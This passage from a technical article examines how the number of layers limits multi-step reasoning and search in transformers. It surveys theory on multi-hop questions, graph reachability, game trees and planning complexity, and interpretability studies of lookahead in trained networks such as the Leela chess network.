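If Jennifer's instructor is Robert, no layer can look up Robert's teacher until an earlier layer has identified Robert. But the model could combine the relations before it knows which person the question is about. "The teacher of the instructor" assigns one of 100 people to each of 100 others, so it can be written as a row of 100 entries, like the rows for the robot in the corridor. The row takes about 660 bits, which would fit into a vector of 768 numbers. For a million people, the row would take about 20 million bits. Doubling is therefore conceivable in a small invented world, though gradient descent produced the step-by-step method even there. It is hardly feasible for everything a large language model knows about real people.

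As with the river in Lisbon, the model can't use a fact about Robert that is stored only in layers below the one that identifies him, so it needs a second copy higher up. The dataset of Yao and colleagues mostly avoids this problem because every question starts in the bottom tier, so each person always comes up at the same hop. In ordinary questions, the same fact may be the first hop in one question and the third in another.

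In 2024, Biran and colleagues found that pretrained language models gave many of their wrong answers to two-hop questions because they completed the first hop in too late a layer. The researchers could correct such errors by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the layers in between, which let the model use the facts stored in those layers on the second run. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes this timing problem.

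Yao and colleagues also prove a linear lower bound. For some sets of relations, a transformer with *H* heads per layer, vectors of length *d* and *p*-bit numbers needs at least

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

layers to answer all *k*-hop questions. The relations come before the person's name in the question, so the mask hides the name from them. Everything the final tokens learn about the relations has to pass through the attention heads, which can carry at most 4*LHdp* bits in total. The proof uses two relations that can produce at least 1.5ᵏ different results when combined in sequences of *k*, and telling these apart takes more than *k*/2 bits.

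The theorem assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question and that *k* is at most the number of people minus two. For 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only above about 1.2 million hops, so it can't explain why the trained models needed five layers for four hops.

### Enough layers, but no solution

A 12-layer model has more than enough layers for two hops but can still fail to learn them. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models only on single facts. In the earlier example, a model would learn who Jennifer's instructor is and who Robert's teacher is, but would never see a question that combines the two. The models failed on questions that combined facts in this way.

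Lin and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in training connects Robert as an answer with Robert as the subject of a question. To test this, they took the vectors a model had computed when answering the first part and inserted them in place of the person's name in the second part. The model could not answer the second part from these vectors.

They then added training examples in which the model only had to repeat the intermediate person's name. With a single relation for the first hop, 12-layer models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. Their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. With a single relation, a one-layer model that spread its attention evenly over the input also succeeded. It had learned to associate Jennifer directly with the final answer. A model can thus answer a two-hop question without making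 two hops, so the number of hops in a question is an unreliable measure of the serial steps the model performs.

Training can also fail when all the links are in the input. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one central node. Given the node at the end of a branch, the model had to name the first node on that branch. A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned this for branches of three nodes but not four, although eight layers are enough for four steps even at one step per layer. Using more layers, longer vectors and more heads did not help.

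In this experiment, each model trained on branches of only one length, and following a branch part of the way did not improve its predictions. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, then either learned the complete method or memorised the training graphs. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long paths learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

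*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also found that depth made little difference in models that carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. On a task with 31 updates in a row, varying the number of layers from two to seven and the number of heads from two to eight did not reliably produce a longer series of internal steps. The training problems seemed to affect what the models learned more than model size did.

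Easier training examples probably account for much of the success in the other experiments. The *k*-hop models of Sanford and colleagues were trained on chains of every length from 0 to 16, and training for the A5 models started with sequences of two moves. Yao and colleagues tested the effect directly by training a model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones. It needed only 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, instead of two million four-hop questions. Mixing all the questions from the beginning helped much less. In staged training, the early layers learned the first hop before the later layers had to build on it.

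The length of training also matters. Pan and colleagues describe several studies in which transformers first memorised their training questions and only much later, often suddenly, began to combine facts correctly. This change, called grokking, came sooner when the training data contained more combined facts for each single fact. Smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also sped it up. A model that fails after a fixed number of training steps may therefore have enough layers for the task but need more training.

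## Which kinds of search fit into a fixed number of layers?

Each step of a search has several possible continuations, whereas each link in a chain of pointers has exactly one successor. The task is to find a continuation that reaches a goal or beats an opponent. The number of layers this takes depends first on how the model gets the states. In an explicit graph, such as a road map, the input lists every state and link. In an implicit state space, the input gives only a starting state and rules, such as a chess position and the rules of chess, so the model has to generate every later state.

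### Finding a route in a listed graph

Pointer doubling handles a single chain of *k* links in about log₂ *k* layers. It also works when paths branch, but each jump then leads to a set of nodes instead of one. Suppose each of *n* nodes has its own position in the text, which stores a row of *n* zeros and ones marking the nodes within *m* links, including the node itself. In the next layer, each position uses its row as the query, and its key is a row with a single 1 in its own node's place. The score between *i* and *j* is then 1 if *i* can reach *j* within *m* links, and 0 otherwise. If the scores are scaled up enough, position *i* spreads its attention evenly over exactly the nodes it can reach and averages their rows. Every entry above zero in the average marks a node within 2*m* links. Without a mask, about log₂ *n* such layers cover all distances.

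Branching requires more width. With three choices per step, eight steps can lead to 3⁸ = 6,561 endpoints. Listing that many 20-bit addresses takes about 131,000 bits, whereas recording a jump along a single chain takes 20. The set is often much smaller because routes meet again. For example, a walker on a square grid who never turns straight back also has three choices per step and 6,561 possible routes, but only 145 squares lie within eight steps of the start. A row of *n* bits, one per location, is always enough to record the set.

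Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, use similar rows to compute, at each position, the number of walks of length *L* from its node to every other node. This takes vectors of length proportional to *n* and a number of layers proportional to *L*. They also prove that if each token holds one row of the link table, even finding two nodes that link to each other requires the product of vector length, precision, heads and layers to grow at least in proportion to *n*. With vectors of length *n*^(1−ε), the depth would have to grow roughly like *n*^ε, so logarithmic depth would not be enough. This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it depends on the input format. If every link has its own token, attention can match the token for *u*→*v* directly with the one for *v*→*u*.

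Large width can also make depth look unnecessary by moving the serial work into an MLP. Yehudai and colleagues distinguish one ring from two with only two attention layers. They collect all *n* links in a single vector of length proportional to *n*, then use an MLP, which in their model can compute any function, to determine whether the links form one ring or two.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) gives widths that are enough to solve several graph problems at logarithmic depth, when the input describes the graph as a list of *N* nodes and links. Vectors of length *N*^ε, for any fixed ε above zero, are enough for undirected connectivity and checking for cycles. For shortest paths and reachability through one-way links, *N*^(1/2+ε) is enough. This width is not unreasonable, since the square root of *N* is 1,000 for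 a million tokens. The paper does not prove that narrower vectors would fail, and it leaves open whether padding tokens could replace the extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction with *n*³ padding tokens later showed that they can, at least for reachability.

Guessing a few routes instead of storing whole sets saves width, but the chance of a good guess falls quickly as routes get longer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a graph with a series of junctions, where two unmarked paths lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. With 20 junctions, random choices follow the shortest route about once in a million attempts. The paper proves a limit for searchers that can only look up the neighbours of nodes they have already found. If each attempt is limited to less than 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, a majority vote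 needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of junctions. A single attempt with somewhat more than twice that length almost always succeeds. Stored sets avoid this problem because all routes to the same junction share one entry.

### Game trees are formulas

In a two-player game, the search has to account for every reply the opponent could make. Suppose the input lists a complete game tree, with each final position marked as a win or a loss for the first player. On the first player's turn, one winning move is enough, so the value of the position is the OR of the values directly below it. On the opponent's turn, the first player has to win after every reply, so the value is the AND. The whole tree is therefore a Boolean formula, and evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1, so a fixed number of layers is not enough for trees of every size unless TC0 equals NC1.

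Bushy trees have few levels, so a model can evaluate them one level at a time. If each position takes one token, a text of a million tokens can hold a tree with 12 levels and three moves per position, or one with four levels and 30 moves per position. Such trees reach the token limit long before the layer limit.

A lopsided tree can have far more levels. Take a long line of play in which each position offers one alternative to continuing the line, and suppose that the value of each alternative is known:

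| Whose turn | Value of the alternative | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| First player (OR) | Win | Win |
| First player (OR) | Loss | Same as the next position on the line |
| Opponent (AND) | Win | Same as the next position on the line |
| Opponent (AND) | Loss | Loss |

Each move on the line has one of three effects: "win", "loss" or "same". Two successive effects combine into one of the same three, because a "win" or "loss" makes everything further down the line irrelevant, and "same" leaves the next effect unchanged. Doubling therefore works here too. If the final positions have scores instead of wins and losses, two numbers describe any stretch of the line, a lower and an upper limit on the score that comes back from its end.

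In a real tree, the alternatives can contain long lines of their own. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* by using a parallel procedure that Wojciech Rytter published in 1985. They prove that a looped transformer can evaluate any AND/OR formula of length *N* without padding tokens, using a number of loops proportional to log *N*. The formula must be in postfix notation, where each operator comes after the two parts it connects. A fixed number of layers can then find both parts for every operator, and the loops fill in the values.

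The theorem extends to other tree-shaped reasoning problems. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) translates every Boolean formula into a tree-shaped question of about the same size, so answering these questions is at least as hard as evaluating formulas.

Trained transformers have performed much worse than the theory allows. When Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognise true formulas in postfix notation, the best looped model reached 75% accuracy and the best model of fixed depth 67%. With the usual notation, looping alone brought no gain. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. On formulas with AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one of two parts is true), the model got more than 98% right when it wrote out its steps. When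 it had to answer directly, it got 59% right on trees with five levels of operators, little better than guessing. Evaluating such a tree takes just five rounds, so the failure probably came from what the model had learned rather than from a lack of layers.

### Why opponents and chance can prevent doubling

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. If the input lists each position only once, the tree becomes a graph, and the formula becomes a circuit in which one gate can feed several others. Expanding the circuit back into a tree can make it vastly larger. For example, a graph with 20 levels of two positions each, where each position leads to both positions on the next level, has 40 positions but about a million lines of play. Evaluating circuits is P-complete even if they contain only AND and OR gates (Machta, DeDeo and colleagues, 2011, *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean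 Circuits*). Without an opponent, all the gates are ORs and the problem is reachability, which takes logarithmic depth, but with an opponent the known general methods take one round per level.

Uncertain outcomes have a similar effect. In a Markov decision process, an action *a* in state *s* earns a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and leads to each possible next state *s*′ with a known probability. If *t* steps remain, the best expected total is

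$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big].$$

The usual method for finding the best plan in a Markov decision process starts from the last step and works backward, one round per step. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is P-complete, even for a fixed number of steps. They also proved that very fast parallel methods exist if each action has only one possible outcome.

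The difference is in how steps combine. If each action has only one possible outcome, a table of the best total reward between each pair of states describes any number of steps, and two such tables combine into one of the same size. If chance determines the next state and the planner has no choices, tables of probabilities combine just as easily. If the planner chooses actions and chance affects their outcomes, the best action depends on the values of several later states at once. Suppose there are ten states with two actions each. From a given state, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 plans for two steps and about two million for three, and the best one depends on the values of the final states. Nobody knows a way to describe a series of such steps that stays short as the number of steps grows.

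| Task, with all states in the input | Description of a stretch | Depth of known methods | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one chain of *k* links | One address | ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2 layers | Constant |
| Reachability through one-way links | A set of nodes | Order of log *N* | *N*^(1/2+ε), or constant with *n*³ padding tokens |
| Finding the winner in a game tree | "Win", "loss" or "same" | Order of log *N* | Constant |
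| Finding the winner in a game graph, or the best plan under chance | No short one known | One round per move | One value per state |

Liu and colleagues base their Serial Scaling Hypothesis on problems like those in the last row. The hypothesis is that progress in areas such as reasoning and decision-making requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth that grows like any fixed power of log *n*. Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that some problems in P are inherently serial. If they are, then all P-complete problems are too, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers couldn't solve those problems even if their depth grew like a fixed power of log *n*. The definition counts many demanding problems as parallel, since it allows depth to grow like (log₂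 *n*)². For a million tokens, that is about 400, more than four times the number of layers in Kimi K3.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, every parallel rule for choosing actions earns less than 1% of the best possible reward in some cases, and the same holds for any other fixed share. In their example, a planner chooses between a circuit of AND and OR gates and a simple chain of gates of known length, then selects gates from the one it chose. If all the selected gates output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise it gets nothing. The result follows because a good choice depends on the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1, and even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. It applies both to rules that pick actions directly and to value functions, which rate the states that each action leads to.

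### When the model has to generate the positions

All the shortcuts above start from a list of states. The text of a chess problem describes only the starting position, so no token holds a later position and there are no jumps between positions to join.

If the state space is small, a model could in principle list the states itself. The sliding puzzle with eight tiles has 181,440 reachable positions, few enough to give each one a padding token. The version with 15 tiles has about ten trillion, which is too many for this approach.

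Doubling is also possible if the effects of moves combine into a short description. A turn of a Rubik's cube moves the same stickers to the same places, whatever their colours. The six centre stickers stay where they are, so a table of where the other 48 go describes any sequence of turns. A written list of chess moves combines in much the same way, into a table of where the piece on each of the 64 squares came from. A model that already had all the moves could therefore find the final position in logarithmically many rounds. But in a search, the model has to find the moves. The legal moves and the best reply depend on the position, so the model usually has to work out one position before it can choose the next move. The known general methods then need additional layers for every move.

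Suppose a model has 60 layers and uses four of them to choose a move and update the board. It can then follow one line of play for up to 60/4 = 15 moves. The figure of four layers is an assumption. With two layers per move, the limit would be 30 moves, and with ten layers per move, it would be six.

To compare different lines, the model also has to carry the results back to the first move. If this takes one more layer per move, the same 60 layers allow 12 moves. The model can work on all lines at the same time, but with three choices per move, 12 moves lead to as many as 531,441 positions. If it has room for only 1,000 positions, it can keep all lines for six moves (3⁶ = 729 positions). To look further ahead, it has to drop most lines early, and it may drop the best one.

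Results about planning suggest that no general shortcut exists. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* describes a problem with only one action, which updates the state according to a circuit. The only question is whether repeating the action ever leads to the goal, yet the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program with polynomial memory can solve. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), planning is NP-complete even if each action has only one precondition and one effect.

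For problems this hard, the total work is a greater obstacle than the number of serial steps, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the input lists every state of a Markov decision process, 20 binary digits are enough to specify a plan of a million steps. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, prove that finding the best first action is EXPTIME-complete when the number of steps is written in binary, so a program that works step by step also needs exponential time in the worst case. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, find that such planning problems range from highly parallelizable ones to ones that need exponential memory, depending on the type of plan and on how the input represents the process. A model's failure on a planning problem therefore doesn't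 by itself show that it had too few layers.

### Easy cases and learned evaluations

These hardness results concern the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Machta and colleagues studied random circuits with the same number of gates on every level. In a circuit with 1,000 two-input gates per level, 40% of them ORs and 60% ANDs, all the gates output 0 after about 31 levels, so adding more levels doesn't change the answer. If the circuit is a game graph, the opponent makes most of the choices, so one can predict without any lookahead that the first player will almost always lose a long game.

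But typical cases are not always easy. If half the gates are ORs and half the inputs are 1, it takes about 1,400 levels for all the gates to agree. With three inputs per gate and a share of ORs between one third and two thirds, the outputs stay mixed for an exponentially long time. Based on this behavior, Machta and colleagues expect that such a circuit has to be evaluated one level at a time, but they do not prove that no shortcut exists.

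A good evaluation can also make deep lookahead unnecessary. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The player to move loses against perfect play if every column contains an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. The game can last 14 moves, but the rule requires only counting, which takes a fixed number of rounds for any number of heaps. With this rule, a player can find a winning move, if there is one, by looking one move ahead.

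No such formula is known for chess, but a network can learn an approximate evaluation from many games. Much of the serial work then happens during training, so the network does not have to repeat it for every position. Liu and colleagues mention a similar approach in reinforcement learning, where a value function that covers only a limited number of future steps can require less depth and still be useful. If a reward's weight falls by 10% with each step of delay, a reward 50 steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its weight. Ignoring later steps does not help in their circuit example, where the whole reward comes at the end.

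Search can still help networks that have learned evaluations. Liu and colleagues present data from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) on networks that play the board game Hex using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The networks played better with larger trees at every level of training, and they could play perfectly only with the search. Depth can also improve the evaluation itself. In a task of controlling a simulated humanoid, networks with eight layers of width 256 outperformed networks with four layers of width 4,096.

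A network that combines a learned evaluation with a short lookahead can play well in games that last much longer than any sequence of moves it could calculate. The number of layers limits how many dependent moves it can calculate, but not how strong its play is. If it plays a move whose benefit appears 30 moves later, it may have recognised a pattern instead of calculating the 30 moves, so strong play is poor evidence of deep search.

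The limit matters more for unfamiliar problems where the usual patterns mislead and only a long, exact calculation gives the answer. Even then, a network that can take 15 steps may be able to plan more than 15 moves ahead, because one step can represent a whole manoeuvre, such as trading queens to reach an endgame it already evaluates as won. P-completeness does not determine how long a plan a particular network can handle.

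## What search procedures have been found inside trained networks?

A network's answers rarely show whether it searches, because a good evaluation can replace deep lookahead, so researchers have studied what happens between the layers. Probes can show that a layer's vectors contain information, such as a later move, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching and ablation provide stronger evidence. Activation patching replaces one vector with the vector from a different input and measures how the answer changes. Ablation removes part of the computation, such as a single attention weight.

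A network that searches works out where several options lead and chooses between them based on the results. A stored heuristic links features of the input directly to an answer. Following a chain of pointers takes serial computation, as search does, but involves no choice between options. Several procedures that researchers describe as search or planning only follow a chain of pointers.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

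Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's links and names the root and a goal at the end of a branch. The model writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, and has only one forward pass to compute each node. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

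The model works backward from the goal because, at a fork, nothing near the current node shows which branch leads there. Its first layer copies each parent into the position of its child, and the goal into the final position. Each later layer can then look up the parent of the node reached so far. If the path runs from the root through A, B and C to the goal, layer 2 finds C, layer 3 finds B and layer 4 finds A, which is the next node to write. Six layers can climb five links.

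Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the head in layer ℓ with its output for another tree that had the same node ℓ − 1 links above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should make no difference. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose original content it doesn't need, such as commas. If the final position has climbed from the goal to B, and a comma position has climbed from B to A, the last layers can join the two partial paths. Replacing the contents of these extra positions did not change predictions for paths of up to four links, changed them very little for five, and changed them significantly for longer paths.

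The last two layers also apply a simple rule, which helps when the partial paths are not enough. They favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a node without children can't lead to a distant goal. The rule works well on long paths because a tree of 16 nodes with one long path has few nodes left for other branches. The model's 99.7% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it traced every path to its end.

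The evidence for the climbing procedure is strong, but climbing requires no choices because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that the way up a tree can be found by chaining links, but a parent can have several children, so finding the way down requires finding the way up first. The model turns a search problem into a chain of lookups, with a heuristic for difficult cases. It climbs only one link per layer, although pointer doubling could make 16 hops in six layers.

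Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root, and they used one token for a node when it appears as a parent and a different token when it appears as a child. A language model reading an ordinary description of a tree may use a different method.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

If nodes can have several parents, working backward from the goal still involves choosing between paths. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied such graphs, with one-way links and no cycles, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong path, whichever is shorter. A wrong path that ends after two steps is easy to rule out, however far away the goal is.

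The main experiment used transformers with six layers, one head per layer and no mask, on graphs of up to 41 nodes. The results depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and a model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included such cases. A model trained on equal shares of every lookahead up to 20, in graphs designed to make heuristics useless, was almost perfect on all the test sets.

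To learn how this model worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then traced what information each important weight depended on. In the procedure they identified, each node's position stores a set of nodes that can reach that node or be reached from it. In each layer, a position merges its set with the set stored at a node on the edge of its own, so the distance searched can double with every layer, as in the theoretical constructions for listed graphs.

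Saparov and colleagues analyzed 2,000 inputs and found this procedure in almost all of them, but not in an untrained network. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the correct path to the final answer. They discarded operations that did not fit the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside the merging. The merges were often smaller than they could have been. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although full doubling would have let it handle much longer lookaheads with the same six layers.

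Learning became much harder as the graphs grew. In another experiment, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer models for each graph size, each from a different random starting point and on 236 million examples. The share of models that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, the amount of training a model needed to find the solution showed no clear relation to its number of parameters.

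Models needed fewer layers when they wrote out their search steps. The researchers trained three-layer models to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. These models could learn the task at every graph size tested, but still struggled more as the graphs grew. Four-layer models that first selected a visited node and then one of its unvisited neighbours had the same problem. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn the depth-first task, but more computation overall.

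Ye and colleagues offer a possible reason why training on large graphs can fail. Their simplified transformers for graph connectivity learn the exact algorithm when the available layers can handle the training graphs. Training on graphs with longer distances pushes them towards a heuristic based on how many links each node has. Removing the oversized graphs made standard transformers learn the algorithm too. But this can't fully explain the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose graphs had only a few dozen nodes, because eight layers of merging could cover distances of more than a hundred links.

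### Hidden planning on star graphs

The task of Xu and colleagues was to name the first node on the branch that leads from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given target. Even 32 layers did not get their small transformer beyond branches of three nodes. They also gave the task to large language models, which had to answer without writing any steps:

| Model | Training examples | Longest branch, in nodes |
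|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, only examples in the prompt | 7 |

The table counts a length if the model did reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches. This standard is generous to GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, which named the correct node in 83% of cases with two six-node branches and 42% with ten. Xu and colleagues count a seven-node branch as seven planning steps, but tracing it from its last node back to its first crosses only six links.

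The models' errors suggest that they trace the branch backward from the target. When models trained on shorter branches were given longer ones, they often named a node on the correct branch other than the first. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. A model that guessed among the centre's neighbours would usually pick a node on a wrong branch. In the small transformer, attention also concentrated on the correct branch in the cases it had learned, moving from the target toward the centre. Xu and colleagues did not test this by changing the attention weights, so the attention evidence is only correlational.

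The limits in the table seem to come from training more than from the number of layers. GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B trained on branches of at most five nodes, but the best models could then handle branches of eight, which they had failed to learn directly. Success also varied erratically with the number of branches, a pattern that a shortage of layers would not produce. At five nodes, Qwen 3 32B learned the task with four and five branches but not with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o learned it with every number except four. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples, and Xu and colleagues concede that more data might raise the limit.

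Better feedback can raise this limit even in small models. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out the backward path, then gradually removed the written steps. With the same eight layers, it then solved graphs with two branches of six nodes in a single forward pass. According to *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), ordinary transformers can solve star graphs perfectly if they learn to predict the tokens of the graph description as well as the path. Training failed without this extra task, and the training budget was occasionally too small even with it.

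Two other studies changed what the model has to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers that also predicted their own next internal vector solved nearly 100% of star graphs at every size tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict two tokens at once, so they had to output the end of the path together with the node before it. This led a two-layer model to reason backward from the end, and an eight-layer model on larger graphs showed the same attention patterns.

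These experiments show that training can produce hidden multi-step computation. But in star graphs, as in trees, there is only one path back from the target, so the experiments provide much stronger evidence that networks can follow a chain than that they can compare options.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Chess engines usually combine a network with an explicit search program that calls the network many times. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search program and trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the engine Stockfish 16 would rate a given move in a given position. The training data contained 15.3 billion such ratings from 10 million games.

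The system runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move that scores highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Solving a puzzle required playing the complete sequence of correct moves, though the system could run the network again at each turn.

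Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network can't have memorised these solutions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. They conclude that transformers can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The small overlap rules out a table of stored positions, but the network could still rely on a large collection of general patterns.

Their tournament also included networks from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, and from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. The policy network proposes a move directly, whereas the value network rates the position after each legal move:

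| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 steps of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In both programs, tree search adds more than 400 points to the better of the two networks, so the networks' internal computation does not replace an explicit search. But the comparison can't show whether the networks do a little searching internally.

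### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a search in a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. Below, a move means one player's move, and layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

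The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should already influence its choice of the knight move.

They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied vectors from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, replacing the vector at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the vector at the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%.

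One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often moves information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one attention weight to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads attend along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks move, and seem to help determine what a piece could do after the third move. A probe correctly predicted the third move's destination in 92% of cases, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

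This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on a future move, but weaker evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and did not check whether Leela compares it with others. They also selected puzzles in which lookahead was likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent replies by moving to the square the first player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. Leela may have learned familiar combinations as whole patterns that include the third move.

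Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's effect was only weakly detectable, and seven moves appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The attention head L12H12 carries information back from both the third and fifth moves, so the network does not seem to reserve separate layers for each move. We therefore can't calculate the number of layers used per move by dividing 15 layers by seven moves.

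Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines with each other. In 609 positions, two first moves were about equally good, and Leela gave each a probability of around one half. Disturbing the vector at the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is closer to search than anything in the earlier study, because the choice depends on where both options lead.

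Other results are harder to reconcile with a general search procedure. The effects depend strongly on which moves share a destination square, and the heads that matter in lines ending in checkmate differ from those that matter elsewhere. A search of a game tree has to account for the opponent's replies, but the opponent's moves have no significant direct effect when no other move in the line goes to the same square, although probes can partly decode them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

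### Correct moves that later layers reject

The clearest evidence for a mixture of lookahead and heuristics comes from Leela's mistakes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would have chosen after each layer. They then let these intermediate versions play against each other:

| After layer | Input only | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
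|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The rating hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises quickly from layer 12, which contains L12H12. The last three layers don't necessarily do most of the calculation, because earlier layers may hold useful information in a form that the output stage can't yet read.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose a different one. In 87% of them, the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, they again found signs of lookahead. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and removing the link in L12H12 made the correct first move less likely.

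The researchers suspected that the late layers give too much weight to safety, so they shifted the vectors in layer 13 in a direction that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so these gains don't prove that the shift released solutions the network had already found. Many chess puzzles reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive would help even without any lookahead. The argument that Leela discards the results of its own lookahead therefore depends mainly on the probes and ablations.

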